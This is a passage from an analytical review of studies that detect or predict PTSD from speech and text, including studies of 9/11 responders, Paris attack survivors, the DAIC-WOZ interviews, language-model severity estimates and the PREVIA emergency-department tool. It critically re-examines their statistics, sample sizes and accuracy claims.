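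The adjusted p-values were 0.014 for "we" words and word length and 0.049 for the other three results, just under the 0.05 threshold. They were adjusted with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the results accepted at that threshold are false alarms. In a November 2020 preprint, Son and colleagues reported an adjusted p-value of 0.031 for anxious language, one of the three results later at 0.049, with an almost identical coefficient of 0.31. Minor changes between the two versions were nearly enough to make this result non-significant.

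The anxious-language result also depends on the statistical adjustments, since the unadjusted correlation with later slope was only 0.16 and its interval included zero. The results for "we" words and word length are more robust, because adjustment barely changed them.

No measure was significantly related to both current severity and later change. Son and colleagues infer that current severity goes with low mood, while anxiety rather than depression determines whether PTSD gets worse. Their results don't establish that contrast. For later change, the interval for anxious language (0.08 to 0.49) overlaps heavily with the one for depressive language (−0.07 to 0.37). One result can be significant and the other not, even if the true effects are equal. Showing a difference would require testing it directly, and the researchers report no such test.

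The results also fit the theories behind the measures less well than Son and colleagues suggest. They see the finding on "I" words as support for the idea that self-focused rumination keeps PTSD going. If so, people who used many "I" words should have improved less over the following years, but the adjusted coefficient for later change was a non-significant 0.13. Similarly, if the mental load of PTSD shortened people's words, responders with severe symptoms should have used shorter words at the interview, but they did not (0.03). Education may better explain the word-length finding.

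Social support is also a doubtful explanation for the result on "we" words. By the time of the interviews, responders had had about ten years to benefit from any such support, yet those who said "we" a lot had barely milder symptoms than the rest (−0.10). This does not rule out the explanation, because the interval is wide enough to allow for a modest benefit.

### How much 75 people can show

The paper's description of its methods implies that the current-severity results come from 113 people and only the results on later change come from 75. But the note under the current-severity table gives the sample size as 75. The width of the confidence intervals shows which number is right, because a larger sample gives narrower intervals.

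All the main results in Son and colleagues' paper almost certainly come from 75 people, although the abstract mentions only the original 124. The paper reports a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.51 for a correlation of 0.32, which is exactly what the standard method gives for a sample of 75. That method converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of people. For an r of 0.32, z is 0.332. With 75 people the standard error is 0.118, so the 95% interval for z is 0.332 ± 1.96 × 0.118, or 0.10 to 0.56, which converts back to 0.10 to 0.51 for r. With 113 people the interval for r would have been 0.14 to 0.48. Oltmanns, Schwartz and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Son's, also put the sample at 75 in a later study, *Artificial Intelligence Language Predictors of Two-Year Trauma-Related Outcomes*.

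The interval for depressive language runs from a link too weak to be of any use to a fairly strong one. At 0.32, depressive language accounts for about a tenth of the variance in PCL scores, and at the two ends of the interval the share would be 1% and 26%. (These figures are approximate, because 0.32 is an adjusted coefficient and not a plain correlation.)

Depressive language accounts for only a tenth of the variance in scores, so it helps very little in estimating one person's score. Someone who guessed the group average of 33.7 for every responder would typically be wrong by 16.2 points, the standard deviation of the scores. Using depressive language as well would reduce the typical error to about 15.3 points.

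Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 75 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.23 to reach ordinary statistical significance, and the correction for multiple tests raises that threshold. If the true correlation were 0.2, the study could have detected it only if chance had made it look considerably larger. The five adjusted results that passed are therefore more likely to be overestimates than underestimates.

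Still, the link with current severity is probably real. In *Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, the preregistered model's scores correlated with PCL scores at 0.38 in the 346 new participants. Because that model was built for PTSD, this result doesn't confirm any particular measure in the oral-history study, but it suggests that interview language correlates with PTSD severity at roughly this strength.

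### Why the results don't show screening accuracy

Son and colleagues report no sensitivity, specificity or cut-off for any of their measures. They treated PTSD severity as a continuous score because earlier work had cast doubt on whether one PCL cut-off suits every group. This is reasonable for research, but it leaves no evidence on how often a clinic using the scores would follow up the right patients.

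A correlation of 0.32 is much too weak for a tool meant to find patients whom doctors overlook. Suppose that 100 patients' PCL scores and language scores both follow a bell curve, that the 20 patients with the highest PCL scores are cases, and that the software flags the 20 with the most depressive language. It would catch about 7 of the 20 cases and miss 13, while picking 20 patients at random would catch 4 on average. The AUC would be about 0.66. Real PCL scores do not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide.

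A score that combines several measures might do better, but Son and colleagues had too few participants to build and test one. They say that larger samples would let researchers tailor models to specific groups. They also write that language scores would not replace a psychiatric evaluation and that the findings may need independent confirmation before wider use. These cautions are in slight tension with their claim that the results can already provide "clinically useful information".

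### How much responders' symptoms normally change

Predicting a trajectory is useful only if people's symptoms change enough over time. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the same health programme. *A 20-year longitudinal cohort study of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Mann, Waszczuk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 81,298 PCL scores from 12,822 responders between 2002 and 2022. The study's preprint, *Long-Term Trajectories of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Symptoms*, reports that about 14% of the responders met the criteria for PTSD.

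Responders' symptoms changed slowly on average. *Polygenic Risk and Exposure Severity Predict Trajectories of PTSD* (Mann, Waszczuk and colleagues, 2025) gives yearly average PCL scores for 5,687 of the responders. The average peaked at 30.0 in 2011 and fell to 26.0 by 2022, or about 0.4 points a year. In every year, half the responders scored 25 or less, close to the minimum of 17. Someone already at 17 can't improve on the PCL, whatever their language suggests.

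Mann and colleagues also found that half of people with PTSD took more than 8.9 years to show a clinically significant improvement, and that about 10% of responders still had elevated symptoms two decades after the attacks. The oral-history study followed participants for an average of 5.5 years, so many of those with PTSD would not yet have improved much. They were also interviewed around the 2011 peak, just before the average responder began to improve slightly. This makes it more likely that some of the supposed worsening was slow improvement.

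Individual scores varied much more over time than the average score did. Correlations between scores on different occasions ranged from 0.84 down to 0.49, and were lower when the assessments were further apart. With a standard deviation of about 13 points, a correlation of 0.84 means that two scores from the same person typically differ by about 7 points. The six-point change that turned the invented responder from improving to worsening is therefore ordinary.

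Fluctuations like these make a slope based on four scores unreliable. If each score is typically about 5 points away from the person's underlying trend, a slope from four scores taken two years apart will typically be wrong by about 1.2 points a year, about three times the average yearly decline since 2011. The Son and colleagues study included people with more than four scores, whose slopes would be more precise, but the regression in its tables gives every person's slope equal weight.

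Noise of this kind normally weakens real links between language and slopes rather than creating false ones. That makes the strongest results harder to believe. If word length correlates at −0.36 with a noisy slope, its correlation with the true slope would have to be even stronger, and few single measurements predict the course of PTSD that well. Mann and colleagues tested a genetic risk score for PTSD symptoms in the 5,687 responders and found that a score one standard deviation above average added only 0.11 points a year to the early rise in symptoms.

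The results on later change may also depend on a handful of people. *Investigating the impact of terrorist attacks on the mental health*, a systematic review of research on emergency responders, describes a study that followed 1,874 police officers for up to 12 years after 9/11. Symptoms stayed low or absent in 76.1% of them, worsened in 12.1%, improved in 7.5% and remained chronic in 4.4%. In a group of 75 with the same pattern, about nine people would get worse and six would improve. The oral-history volunteers had more symptoms than most responders, so the real numbers were probably higher. Mann and colleagues found that trajectories form a continuous range rather than separate groups, so these counts are approximate.

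No software can predict every change in symptoms from an interview. Ringwald and colleagues found that responders' symptoms tended to rise after stressful events such as losing a job or being injured. A transcript may contain signs that someone copes badly with stress, but it can't show that they will lose a job three years later.

### A second study, using voicemails

Oltmanns and colleagues applied the same kind of model to much shorter recordings from a different group of responders in the Stony Brook programme. Over two weeks, participants left voicemails about the best and worst parts of their day and how they had responded to each. This everyday speech is much closer to what a family doctor might hear than an hour of talk about 9/11. The researchers excluded anyone who said fewer than 200 words in total, which left 174 people with an average of 1,015 words each, or less than seven minutes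 of speech.

Existing models scored the voicemails for nine traits, including anxiety, depression, anger and stress. Two years later, 147 of the participants completed the PCL-5. Their average would be 12.0 on the usual scale, which scores each item from 0 to 4, so most of the group had few symptoms. The reported average is 32.0 because the researchers scored each item from 1 to 5.

Several language scores predicted PTSD symptoms two years later, most strongly those for stress, depression and neuroticism. Some added a little information beyond a questionnaire about the same trait. When Oltmanns and colleagues predicted PTSD symptoms from both a questionnaire and a language score for neuroticism, the coefficient was 0.60 for the questionnaire and 0.17 for the language score.

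People who have symptoms now are likely to have them later, so it is easier to predict who will have symptoms in two years than whose symptoms will change. Once the researchers accounted for participants' initial symptoms, only two links remained. Angry language predicted increases in depression, and language typical of open-minded people predicted increases in acid reflux. No language score predicted a rise in PTSD symptoms. Oltmanns and colleagues had not expected to predict change, since most participants had chronic symptoms and two years is a short time. They did not test "we" words or word length. Anxious language, the only measure associated with higher symptom slopes in the oral-history study, did not predict worsening PTSD in this group, which was about twice as large.

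## Studies that detect current PTSD from interviews

The oral-history and voicemail studies correlated language with symptom scores, but neither tested whether software could identify people with PTSD. Quillivic and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested this. Kaliosis and colleagues tested how closely language models could estimate PCL scores in a much larger group of 9/11 responders. Two of the three teams also asked people to rate the same kind of transcripts, which gives some idea of how much evidence of PTSD the transcripts contain.

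### What the participants talked about

After the attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, a French research programme interviewed 934 volunteers, from survivors to residents of a provincial town. Quillivic and colleagues selected the 148 who had been closest to the violence, 110 people directly exposed to it and 38 witnesses. Five to eleven months after the attacks, an interviewer had asked them to talk about that day. The researchers kept each account only up to when the person got home or reached a hospital, which left an average of 5,553 words. The text therefore contained almost nothing about the following months, when PTSD would have developed, so any signs of it had to come from how people described the night of the attacks.

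Psychiatrists who specialised in PTSD made the reference diagnoses from answers to a separate trauma interview, which the team had checked against an established diagnostic interview in 85 of the 934 volunteers. They judged that 70 of the 148 people had PTSD, 42 had "partial" PTSD and 36 had neither. People with partial PTSD relived the event and suffered distress and impairment as a result, but did not meet all the criteria. The researchers counted partial cases as positive, for a total of 112 (76%).

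Chen and colleagues used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews by Ellie, a virtual interviewer. Human operators controlled Ellie's replies. The interviews began with neutral questions to put people at ease, followed by more specific ones about symptoms of distress. Participants filled in the PCL-C afterwards, and 56 of them (30%) met its criteria for PTSD.

The 1,437 people in Kaliosis and colleagues' study belonged to the Stony Brook health programme. During a visit, each sat in a private room and spoke for at least a minute in response to each question on a screen. Some questions were ordinary, such as "How are you?" and "How's the family?", while others were about 9/11 or the worst events of the past five years. The recordings averaged 7.5 minutes and 698 words. Of the three sets of recordings, these are probably the closest to what a patient might say at a check-up.

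| Study | People | Speech | Reference standard | Share with PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quillivic and colleagues | 148 | Account of the night of the attacks | Psychiatrists' ratings of a trauma interview | 76%, including partial PTSD |
| Chen and colleagues | 189 | Interview that moves on to symptoms | PCL-C | 30% |
| Kaliosis and colleagues | 1,437 | Short answers to general questions | Score on the 17-item PCL | Not applicable (severity score) |

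### How much a human reader can tell

Quillivic and colleagues gave 70 of the Paris accounts to a psychiatrist who knew nothing about the speakers. The psychiatrist judged whether each person had each group of DSM-5 symptoms and whether they had full or partial PTSD, treating a symptom as absent if the text contained no clear evidence of it. The psychiatrist's diagnoses had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 65%, with a reported AUC of 0.72.

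That AUC probably understates what the psychiatrist could do. The answers were yes or no, so the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A rating from 1 to 10 would have separated confident judgements from doubtful ones and probably given a higher AUC. The estimate is also imprecise, because with 70 accounts the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.82. A different psychiatrist might also have done better or worse.

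The psychiatrist was best at detecting symptoms of arousal (AUC 0.80) and barely better than chance at detecting avoidance (0.56). The weak result for avoidance is unsurprising, because people who come to a film studio to describe the attacks at length are not strongly avoiding the subject, and their accounts end before most avoidance could have begun.

Kaliosis and colleagues asked two graduate students in clinical psychology, whom they call experts, to estimate PCL scores from 187 transcripts. The students worked under a licensed psychologist and first practised on 70 interviews, learning the real score after each one. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the responders' own PCL scores. On the same transcripts, GPT-5 reached 0.59 and a Llama model reached 0.53, both significantly higher than the students. A smaller model trained on PCL scores reached 0.45.

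The students' agreement with each other was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so careless reading does not explain why their ratings correlated only modestly with the responders' own answers on the PCL. Discussing their ratings after every 50 transcripts may have helped them agree, although they did not go back and change scores.

GPT-5's lead shows that the transcripts contained information about PCL scores that the students missed or weighted badly, but not that GPT-5 is better at recognising PTSD. A good clinician might rightly discount some people's tendency to rate every questionnaire item highly, which would lower the clinician's correlation with the PCL. A CAPS-5 interview with each responder could have shown which estimates were more accurate. The comparison also slightly favoured the software, because the researchers first selected the best-performing language models from a larger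 set.

### Separating people with and without PTSD

For their own software, Quillivic and colleagues measured 80 features of each Paris account and used 55 of them in three fairly simple models. They trained each model on four-fifths of the accounts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. The best model, a logistic regression, had an average AUC of 0.69. Its results varied a lot between splits (a standard deviation of 0.09) because each test group contained about 30 people, of whom only about seven did not have PTSD.

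The researchers also trained a neural network directly on the text, without specifying which features to look for. It did worse, with an AUC of 0.64. One likely reason is that 148 accounts are very few for a network to learn from. Another is that the researchers split the text into 512-token passages and labeled each with the speaker's diagnosis, so many passages labeled "PTSD" may have contained no sign of it.

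People with full or partial PTSD used more words about death, the body and physical sensations. They also repeated themselves more, hesitated more and used the passive voice more often. They did not use more negative emotional words, although studies of social media commonly find that people with PTSD do. Quillivic and colleagues suggest that this is because everyone in their study was describing a terrible night. What people were describing may also have affected the study's strongest markers. Someone who lay among the dead has more reason to mention death, so the model may partly measure what happened to people rather than whether they have PTSD.

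The Paris study's abstract describes the psychiatrist's result as comparable to that of a standard questionnaire (AUC about 0.80). The main text supports this only with an average of 0.76 from a different study, which compared the PCL-5 questionnaire with a diagnostic interview. The Paris study therefore did not test a questionnaire and a transcript tool on the same people. Its results for the psychiatrist (0.72) and the logistic regression (0.69) are too imprecise to show which was better.

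Chen and colleagues compared more modern methods and got higher figures, but the ranking in the first version of their paper is unreliable. That version reported sensitivities of 0.786 for zero-shot prompting and 0.927 for few-shot prompting. The fifth of the interviews they kept for testing would include about 11 people with PTSD, but a sensitivity of 0.927 requires at least 41. The few-shot figure fits 51 out of 55 people, the number with PTSD after excluding the one whose transcript served as an example in the prompt. The zero-shot figure fits 44 out of all 56.

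The researchers therefore almost certainly tested the prompted models on nearly all the interviews and the trained models on only about 38. In a group that small, detecting one more person with PTSD raises sensitivity by nine percentage points. LLaMA's embeddings could easily have ranked first in that version by luck.

The July 2025 revision fixed this with five-fold cross-validation. The researchers divided the interviews into five groups, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. LLaMA's embeddings fell to fourth of the six main methods. The January 2026 abstract by Chen and colleagues keeps the revised figures.

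| Method | AUC | AUPRC | Sensitivity and specificity | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, few-shot | 0.875 | 0.737 | 80% | 63% | 0.71 |
| SentenceBERT embeddings | 0.856 | 0.758 | 80% | 63% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1, zero-shot | 0.841 | 0.701 | 75% | 56% | 0.64 |
| LLaMA embeddings | 0.835 | 0.693 | 75% | 55% | 0.64 |
| Mental-RoBERTa | 0.786 | 0.675 | 70% | 49% | 0.57 |
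| Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning | 0.705 | 0.579 | 68% | 47% | 0.56 |

The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is roughly the average positive predictive value across all cut-offs. Random scores would get about 0.30 here, because 30% of the participants had PTSD. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, which is low if either is low.

The last three columns are approximate. Chen and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. They set each cut-off where the false-positive and false-negative rates were equal, so sensitivity and specificity must both be close to that average. The other two figures are calculated from these values and the share of participants with PTSD.

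Neither method is clearly better. SentenceBERT's embeddings lead on AUPRC and few-shot prompting leads on AUC, but both gaps are about 0.02. SentenceBERT's AUPRC varied by 0.128 between test groups, and the 95% interval for the few-shot AUC runs from about 0.81 to 0.94. A simple logistic regression on SentenceBERT's embeddings matched a language model with 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. SentenceBERT is much smaller and cheaper to run, but this approach needs training interviews with known results.

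Extra training on relevant text seems to help. Mental-RoBERTa, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained further on mental health posts from Reddit, had an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.723 for the ordinary version. Asking Llama to reason through the symptoms before answering made its results much worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model recognises PTSD through patterns that it can't easily apply as explicit rules. That is possible, but they tried only one such prompt, and it limited the reasoning to 100 words.

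### Errors among people with moderate symptoms

All six methods made most of their mistakes on people whose symptoms were neither very mild nor very severe. Chen and colleagues grouped participants into bands by PCL-C score. Among people without PTSD, the few-shot model correctly classified 94.4% of those who scored 17 to 19, but only 62.5% of those who scored 31 to 56. Judging by the percentages, it wrongly flagged 2 of 36 people in the lowest band and 12 of 32 in the highest. In this group, Mental-RoBERTa correctly classified only 46.9% of the highest band, slightly worse than chance.

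Among people with PTSD, most methods were more accurate when symptoms were more severe. The few-shot model detected PTSD in all of those who scored 63 or more, and the method using SentenceBERT embeddings detected it in 85.7% of them.

The labels are part of the difficulty. People with PTSD in this dataset scored as low as 39 on the PCL-C, and people without it scored as high as 56, so two people with the same total could have opposite labels. Chen and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between clinical interviews and questionnaires, but they also write that the labels came from the PCL-C. More likely, the labels depend on which symptoms a person reported as well as on the total. To classify a high scorer with no avoidance correctly, software would have to detect that avoidance was missing, and the psychiatrist in Paris found avoidance the hardest symptom to spot.

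These errors also affect how to interpret the overall AUC. About a quarter of the people without PTSD scored 19 or less, meaning they had almost no symptoms. They are easy to distinguish from people with PTSD, so including them raises the AUC, but doctors seldom need software to rule out PTSD in such patients. Accuracy was also much lower among people without depression.

### Estimating severity with language models

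Kaliosis and colleagues avoided the problem of labels by asking models to estimate the PCL score itself. They tested 11 language models under many conditions. In the main comparison, the models scored each of four symptom groups without being given any example transcripts, and the researchers combined the four scores into a total.

| Model | Correlation with PCL score | Average error, in points |
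|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.316 | 17.21 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.426 | 10.95 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 0.426 | 13.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 670 billion | 0.368 | 11.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.331 | 13.66 |
| o3-mini | 0.383 | 8.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.441 | 7.89 |
| Small model trained on PCL scores | 0.421 | 8.01 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did much better than the smallest one, but the 405-billion version had the same correlation as the 70-billion one and larger errors. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of its models, but its newer ones did better than its older ones. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so current models may do better still.

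The small trained model performed nearly as well as GPT-5. It belongs to the same research project as *Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, whose preregistered models reached 0.38 in new participants. That is only slightly lower than the small model's 0.421, which suggests that little of the small model's performance came from overfitting.

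#### Context and reasoning

Background information in the prompt had mixed effects. With no background, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached a correlation of 0.443 when asked for a single total. Telling it that the speakers were talking about life after 9/11 raised this to 0.470. Giving it the interview questions lowered it to 0.412, and combining symptom definitions, interview questions and a request for evidence lowered it to 0.413. A developer would therefore have to test each addition.

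Telling the model how PCL scores are usually distributed, with most people between 17 and 30, had the most striking effect. The average error fell from 11.02 points to 7.80, but the correlation barely changed (0.443 to 0.452). The model had been scoring much too high overall, and the extra information corrected this but hardly improved its ability to tell which responders were more severely affected.

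Some models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Moving o3-mini from low to high effort raised its correlation from 0.388 to 0.422 and cut its average error from 9.56 points to 8.23, with about five times as much reasoning. GPT-5's correlation rose less, from 0.438 to 0.451. Telling a model to think step by step had no consistent effect. Together with Chen and colleagues' result, this suggests that reasoning helps models trained to do it but not necessarily others.

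The form of the question may matter more than the factors above. The Llama model did better when it estimated a single total than when it scored four groups of symptoms. A separate table in the paper gives GPT-5 a correlation of 0.522, which also seems to be for single totals because the Llama figures beside it match the single-total results. If so, asking for a single total raised GPT-5's correlation by 0.08, several times the gain from extra reasoning.

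The study's best result, a correlation of 0.565, came from averaging GPT-5's single totals with the small trained model's estimates. The fair comparison is with the 0.522 for GPT-5's single totals alone; comparing it with 0.441 exaggerates the gain from combining models. The share of variance in PCL scores that the estimates account for rises from 27% to 32%, which is a useful gain given that the small model adds almost nothing to the cost.

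#### Whether the errors are small

Most responders score near the bottom of the PCL's scale, which runs from 17 to 85, so an average error of 7.89 points is less impressive than it sounds. Giving everyone the same score would not be far wrong either. Kaliosis and colleagues do not report the mean or spread of the PCL scores, but their rescaled results allow an estimate.

Rescaling gives a model's estimates the same mean and spread as the real scores. The average error should then be about √(2(1 − r)) times the average distance between a real score and the mean, where r is the correlation between the estimates and the real scores. After rescaling, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.434 and an average error of 8.25 points. The square root is 1.064, so the average distance from the mean should be about 8.25 / 1.064, or 7.8 points. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives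 8.3 points.

Guessing the mean for every responder would therefore miss by about 8 points on average, which is not meaningfully worse than GPT-5. GPT-5's estimates are still more useful because they rank responders roughly by severity, but an individual's estimated score means little. With a correlation of 0.44 between estimated and real scores, even perfect adjustment would bring the average error only about 10% below that of guessing the mean, to roughly 7.2 points.

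#### Why the correlation changes between groups

The paper reports several easily confused correlations between language models' estimates and PCL scores. For GPT-5, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.522 across the full group and 0.59 in the 187 transcripts the students read. A model the paper does not name reached 0.634 in 705 responders who had also completed a questionnaire about negative emotions.

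The two figures for the full group probably differ because of the prompt. Chance is a poor explanation for the 0.634, because the 95% interval for that correlation in 705 people is 0.59 to 0.68, which excludes 0.522. Chance could explain the gap between 0.522 and 0.59, since the interval for a correlation of 0.59 in 187 people is 0.49 to 0.68.

Another possible reason is that some groups vary more in severity than others. Suppose a tool's estimate is always the person's PCL score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a group whose PCL scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, as in the wider Stony Brook programme, the correlation is:

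13 / √(13² + 20²) = 0.54

The same tool would reach 0.63 among the oral-history volunteers, whose scores had a standard deviation of 16.2. It would be no more accurate, but people who differ more are easier to rank. Without the spread of scores in each group, we can't tell how much of the difference this explains, but it is a good reason not to quote 0.59 or 0.634 as GPT-5's general accuracy.

#### Comparison with clinicians' diagnoses

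Kaliosis and colleagues also compared the estimates with PTSD diagnoses in the responders' medical records. GPT-5's AUC was 0.753. A responder counted as a case if they had received any diagnosis of PTSD related to the World Trade Center since September 2001, even if they had recovered years earlier. This probably makes GPT-5 look worse at detecting current PTSD than it is.

The preregistered models in *Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* had an AUC of 0.76 for PTSD diagnosis in 346 new participants. Demographics and trauma exposure alone reached 0.61, so the language added information beyond what a clinic might already know. GPT-5's advantage in estimating PCL scores may therefore not carry over to diagnosis, though the two figures come from different people.

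### Whether the models' reasons hold up

A doctor who received a high score for a patient would want to know the reasons for it. In Kaliosis and colleagues' study, three students checked 359 claims from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's explanations. They judged that 88.9% of the claims repeated something the speaker had directly said and another 6.4% were reasonable inferences from the transcript. The check covered only the Llama model, so it provides no evidence about GPT-5's explanations.

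The inferences were less reliable than the quotations. About 11% of claims contained an incorrect inference, or nearly one per transcript, and at least one student saw an incorrect inference in 18.9% of claims. Agreement among the students was 0.42 on whether claims had support and 0.58 on whether inferences were correct, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a third question, the students judged whether the model had overestimated or underestimated the severity of what the person described. Agreement was 0.04, barely better than chance, and the researchers dropped the question. This leaves a large gap because the model's output is a severity score, and the check suggests only that the model's evidence is mostly real, not that it justifies the score. The check also couldn't detect omissions, because if a patient mentioned nightmares and the model's explanation left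 them out, the students would have no false claim to mark.

### Why the studies reach different accuracies

The best AUCs for software were 0.69 in Paris, about 0.75 for diagnoses among the 9/11 responders and 0.875 in the interviews with Ellie. What people talked about, who was in the comparison group and how researchers defined PTSD probably explain more of the differences between the studies than the choice of model does. Better models do help to some extent, since GPT-5 beat the small trained model on the same 187 transcripts.

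Ellie asked people about their distress, so many transcripts probably contained descriptions of symptoms, whereas the Paris accounts ended before most symptoms could have started. Detecting PTSD is much easier when a transcript includes statements like "I can't sleep" than when it only describes escaping from a concert hall.

The comparison groups also differed. Everyone in the Paris study had been through the attacks, and the people without PTSD told stories similar to those of the people with it. In the interviews with Ellie, many of the people without PTSD had almost no symptoms of any kind. The Paris researchers also counted partial PTSD as positive, which further narrowed the difference between the positive and negative groups.

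The reference standards probably widened the gap. The participants Ellie interviewed filled in the PCL-C soon afterwards, so those who were willing to talk about their distress may also have been willing to report it on paper. A tool can score well by detecting that willingness. In the Paris study, psychiatrists judged who had PTSD, and in the 9/11 study, the diagnoses could be many years old.

Positive predictive values are even harder to compare. The two best methods for the interviews with Ellie reached about 63%. Software that flagged everyone in the Paris group would have reached 76%, because 76% of that group had PTSD.

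## Studies that predict later PTSD from early accounts

Some tools are designed to predict PTSD from what people say in the first hours or weeks after a trauma. The most striking result so far is from PREVIA, an ensemble of large language models that Victoria Mueller and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in November 2026. Older studies that counted words found much weaker signals, and a study of daily diaries shows that the usual tests can easily overstate how well such software works.

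### PREVIA in the emergency department

Mueller's team recorded 145 patients at two New York City trauma centres within 24 hours of their injuries, explaining how they had ended up in the emergency department. One month later, clinicians interviewed the same patients with the CAPS-5 and diagnosed PTSD in 43. PREVIA had flagged 41 of the 43, a sensitivity of 95%, according to Psychiatric News. With only 43 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be good for a screening tool.

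PREVIA's weakness is false positives. Psychiatric News gives a precision of 50%, so about half of the patients PREVIA flagged did not develop PTSD. The other results can be calculated from that figure to within one or two patients.

| | PTSD at one month | No PTSD at one month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREVIA flagged | 41 | about 41 | about 82 |
| PREVIA cleared | 2 | about 61 | about 63 |
| Total | 43 | 102 | 145 |

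PREVIA's specificity was about 60% (61 of 102). It flagged more than half of the patients, so a hospital that followed up every flag would have many people to call.

Psychiatric News also reports an overall accuracy of 78.5%. This is almost certainly the average of PREVIA's sensitivity and specificity, not the share of patients it classified correctly. The average gives the 43 people with PTSD as much weight as the 102 without it. Based on the numbers in the table, it is 78%, and it would be 78.6% with 39 false positives instead of 41. By the same numbers, PREVIA classified 102 of the 145 patients correctly, or 70%. If it had classified 78.5% correctly, or 114 patients, there would have been 29 false positives and a precision of 59%, which the other figures rule out.

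On these numbers, PREVIA is better at ruling out PTSD than at predicting who will develop it. About 30% of all the patients developed PTSD, compared with 50% of those PREVIA flagged and 3% (2 of 63) of those it did not flag.

Some of the false positives had PTSD symptoms but not the full disorder. When the researchers lowered the CAPS-5 cut-off to include such patients, the number of cases rose from 43 to 58, and PREVIA flagged 52 of the 58. If its flags stayed the same, 11 of the 15 added cases had previously counted as false positives. That would leave about 30 flagged patients with neither full nor partial PTSD.

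#### The comparison with a clinician

Mueller's team also had a clinician with emergency department experience judge the accounts of 30 of the 145 patients, chosen at random. According to Psychiatric News, the clinician and PREVIA were about equally accurate. But *NYU Says AI Tool Flagged All 30 Later PTSD Cases* (2026), from the news site EconoTimes, reported that all 30 patients later developed PTSD, and that PREVIA flagged all of them while the clinician flagged 89%.

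That version is probably a misreading. No whole number of patients out of 30 comes to 89%, because 26 is 87% and 27 is 90%. But 8 out of 9 is 89%, and 43 of the 145 people developed PTSD, so a random group of 30 should include about nine cases. Most likely, nine of the 30 developed PTSD, and PREVIA flagged all nine while the clinician flagged eight. If this inference from the percentages is right, the software and the clinician differed by one patient, and a perfect score on nine cases is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 70%.

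Neither news report gives the clinician's number of false positives, which matters just as much. A clinician who caught eight of nine cases and wrongly flagged only a few healthy patients would be more useful than PREVIA.

#### What PREVIA has still to show

PREVIA's results are about early PTSD. Some people who meet the criteria after one month will recover over the next few months without treatment, and others will develop PTSD later. A hospital deciding whom to treat would also want to know who will still be ill after six months or a year.

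The researchers also excluded patients too badly hurt to consent, who may be at the highest risk, so the sample did not represent everyone who comes to a trauma centre. According to EconoTimes, NYU did not say in its announcement whether the team tested the system on different patients from those used to develop it. If the team adjusted PREVIA's prompts or threshold on the same 145 people, the result of 41 out of 43 is probably better than the system would achieve with new patients.

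The bigger gap is the lack of a comparison with a simpler method. Patients who are visibly terrified, or who say they thought they were going to die, are at higher risk, and a nurse might also identify them by asking three questions. According to EconoTimes, PREVIA checks for protective factors such as coping skills and social support as well as signs of risk, so it may well add useful information. Only a comparison with a questionnaire given the same day would show whether it does.

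### Word counts after an assault

Birgit Kleim and colleagues ran such a test in 2018 with much simpler software. For *Early Linguistic Markers of Trauma-Specific Processing Predict Post-trauma Adjustment*, they recruited people who had gone to the emergency department of a large city teaching hospital after an assault. About 18 days after the assault, 163 of them described it aloud in as much detail as they could, then described a bad but non-traumatic event from around the same time. The researchers ran both accounts through the word-counting program LIWC. They measured PTSD symptoms with a questionnaire at about two weeks and an interview at six months.

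Early symptoms and verbal intelligence together accounted for 31% of the variance in symptoms at six months. Word use in the account of the other event added 4%, but this was not statistically significant. Adding word use in the account of the assault explained a further 7%, a statistically significant increase. People had more symptoms at six months if they used more "I" words, more words about death, and fewer words such as "cause" and "know" that suggest thinking the event through. Their use of negative emotion words did not predict their symptoms.

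Seven per cent is a real but small gain. The six-month scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. A prediction from everything except the assault account would typically be wrong by about 8.1 points, and adding that account would reduce the error to about 7.6. Even this overstates the gain, because Kleim and colleagues fitted the formula and measured its fit on the same people (137, judging by the statistics they report). The standard correction for the number of variables reduces the gain from 7 percentage points to 4 or 5.

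The result for words about death is the least reliable. The average account of the assault was 786 words long, and 0.03% of it was words about death, or about one such word for every four people. Most people can't have used any, so the finding depends on the few who did. As in the Paris study, such words may partly reflect how much danger people were in. They are of little use for screening because they give no information about people who don't use them.

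When the researchers tested the language measures together with questionnaires about how people had experienced the assault, only "I" words and a questionnaire on mental defeat, the feeling of having given up during the attack, still predicted later symptoms. Mental defeat was about three times as strong a predictor as "I" words. Together they accounted for 34% of the variance in later symptoms. The symptom questionnaire from the second week correlated at 0.60 with later symptoms, so it alone accounted for 36%.

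In this study, "I" words predicted later symptoms when people talked about the assault but not when they talked about something else that had upset them. The second account was much shorter, at 211 words on average, which makes its percentages noisier and could partly explain the difference. If the difference is real, though, software analyzing a primary care patient's description of back pain would miss the signal.

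### Children's accounts

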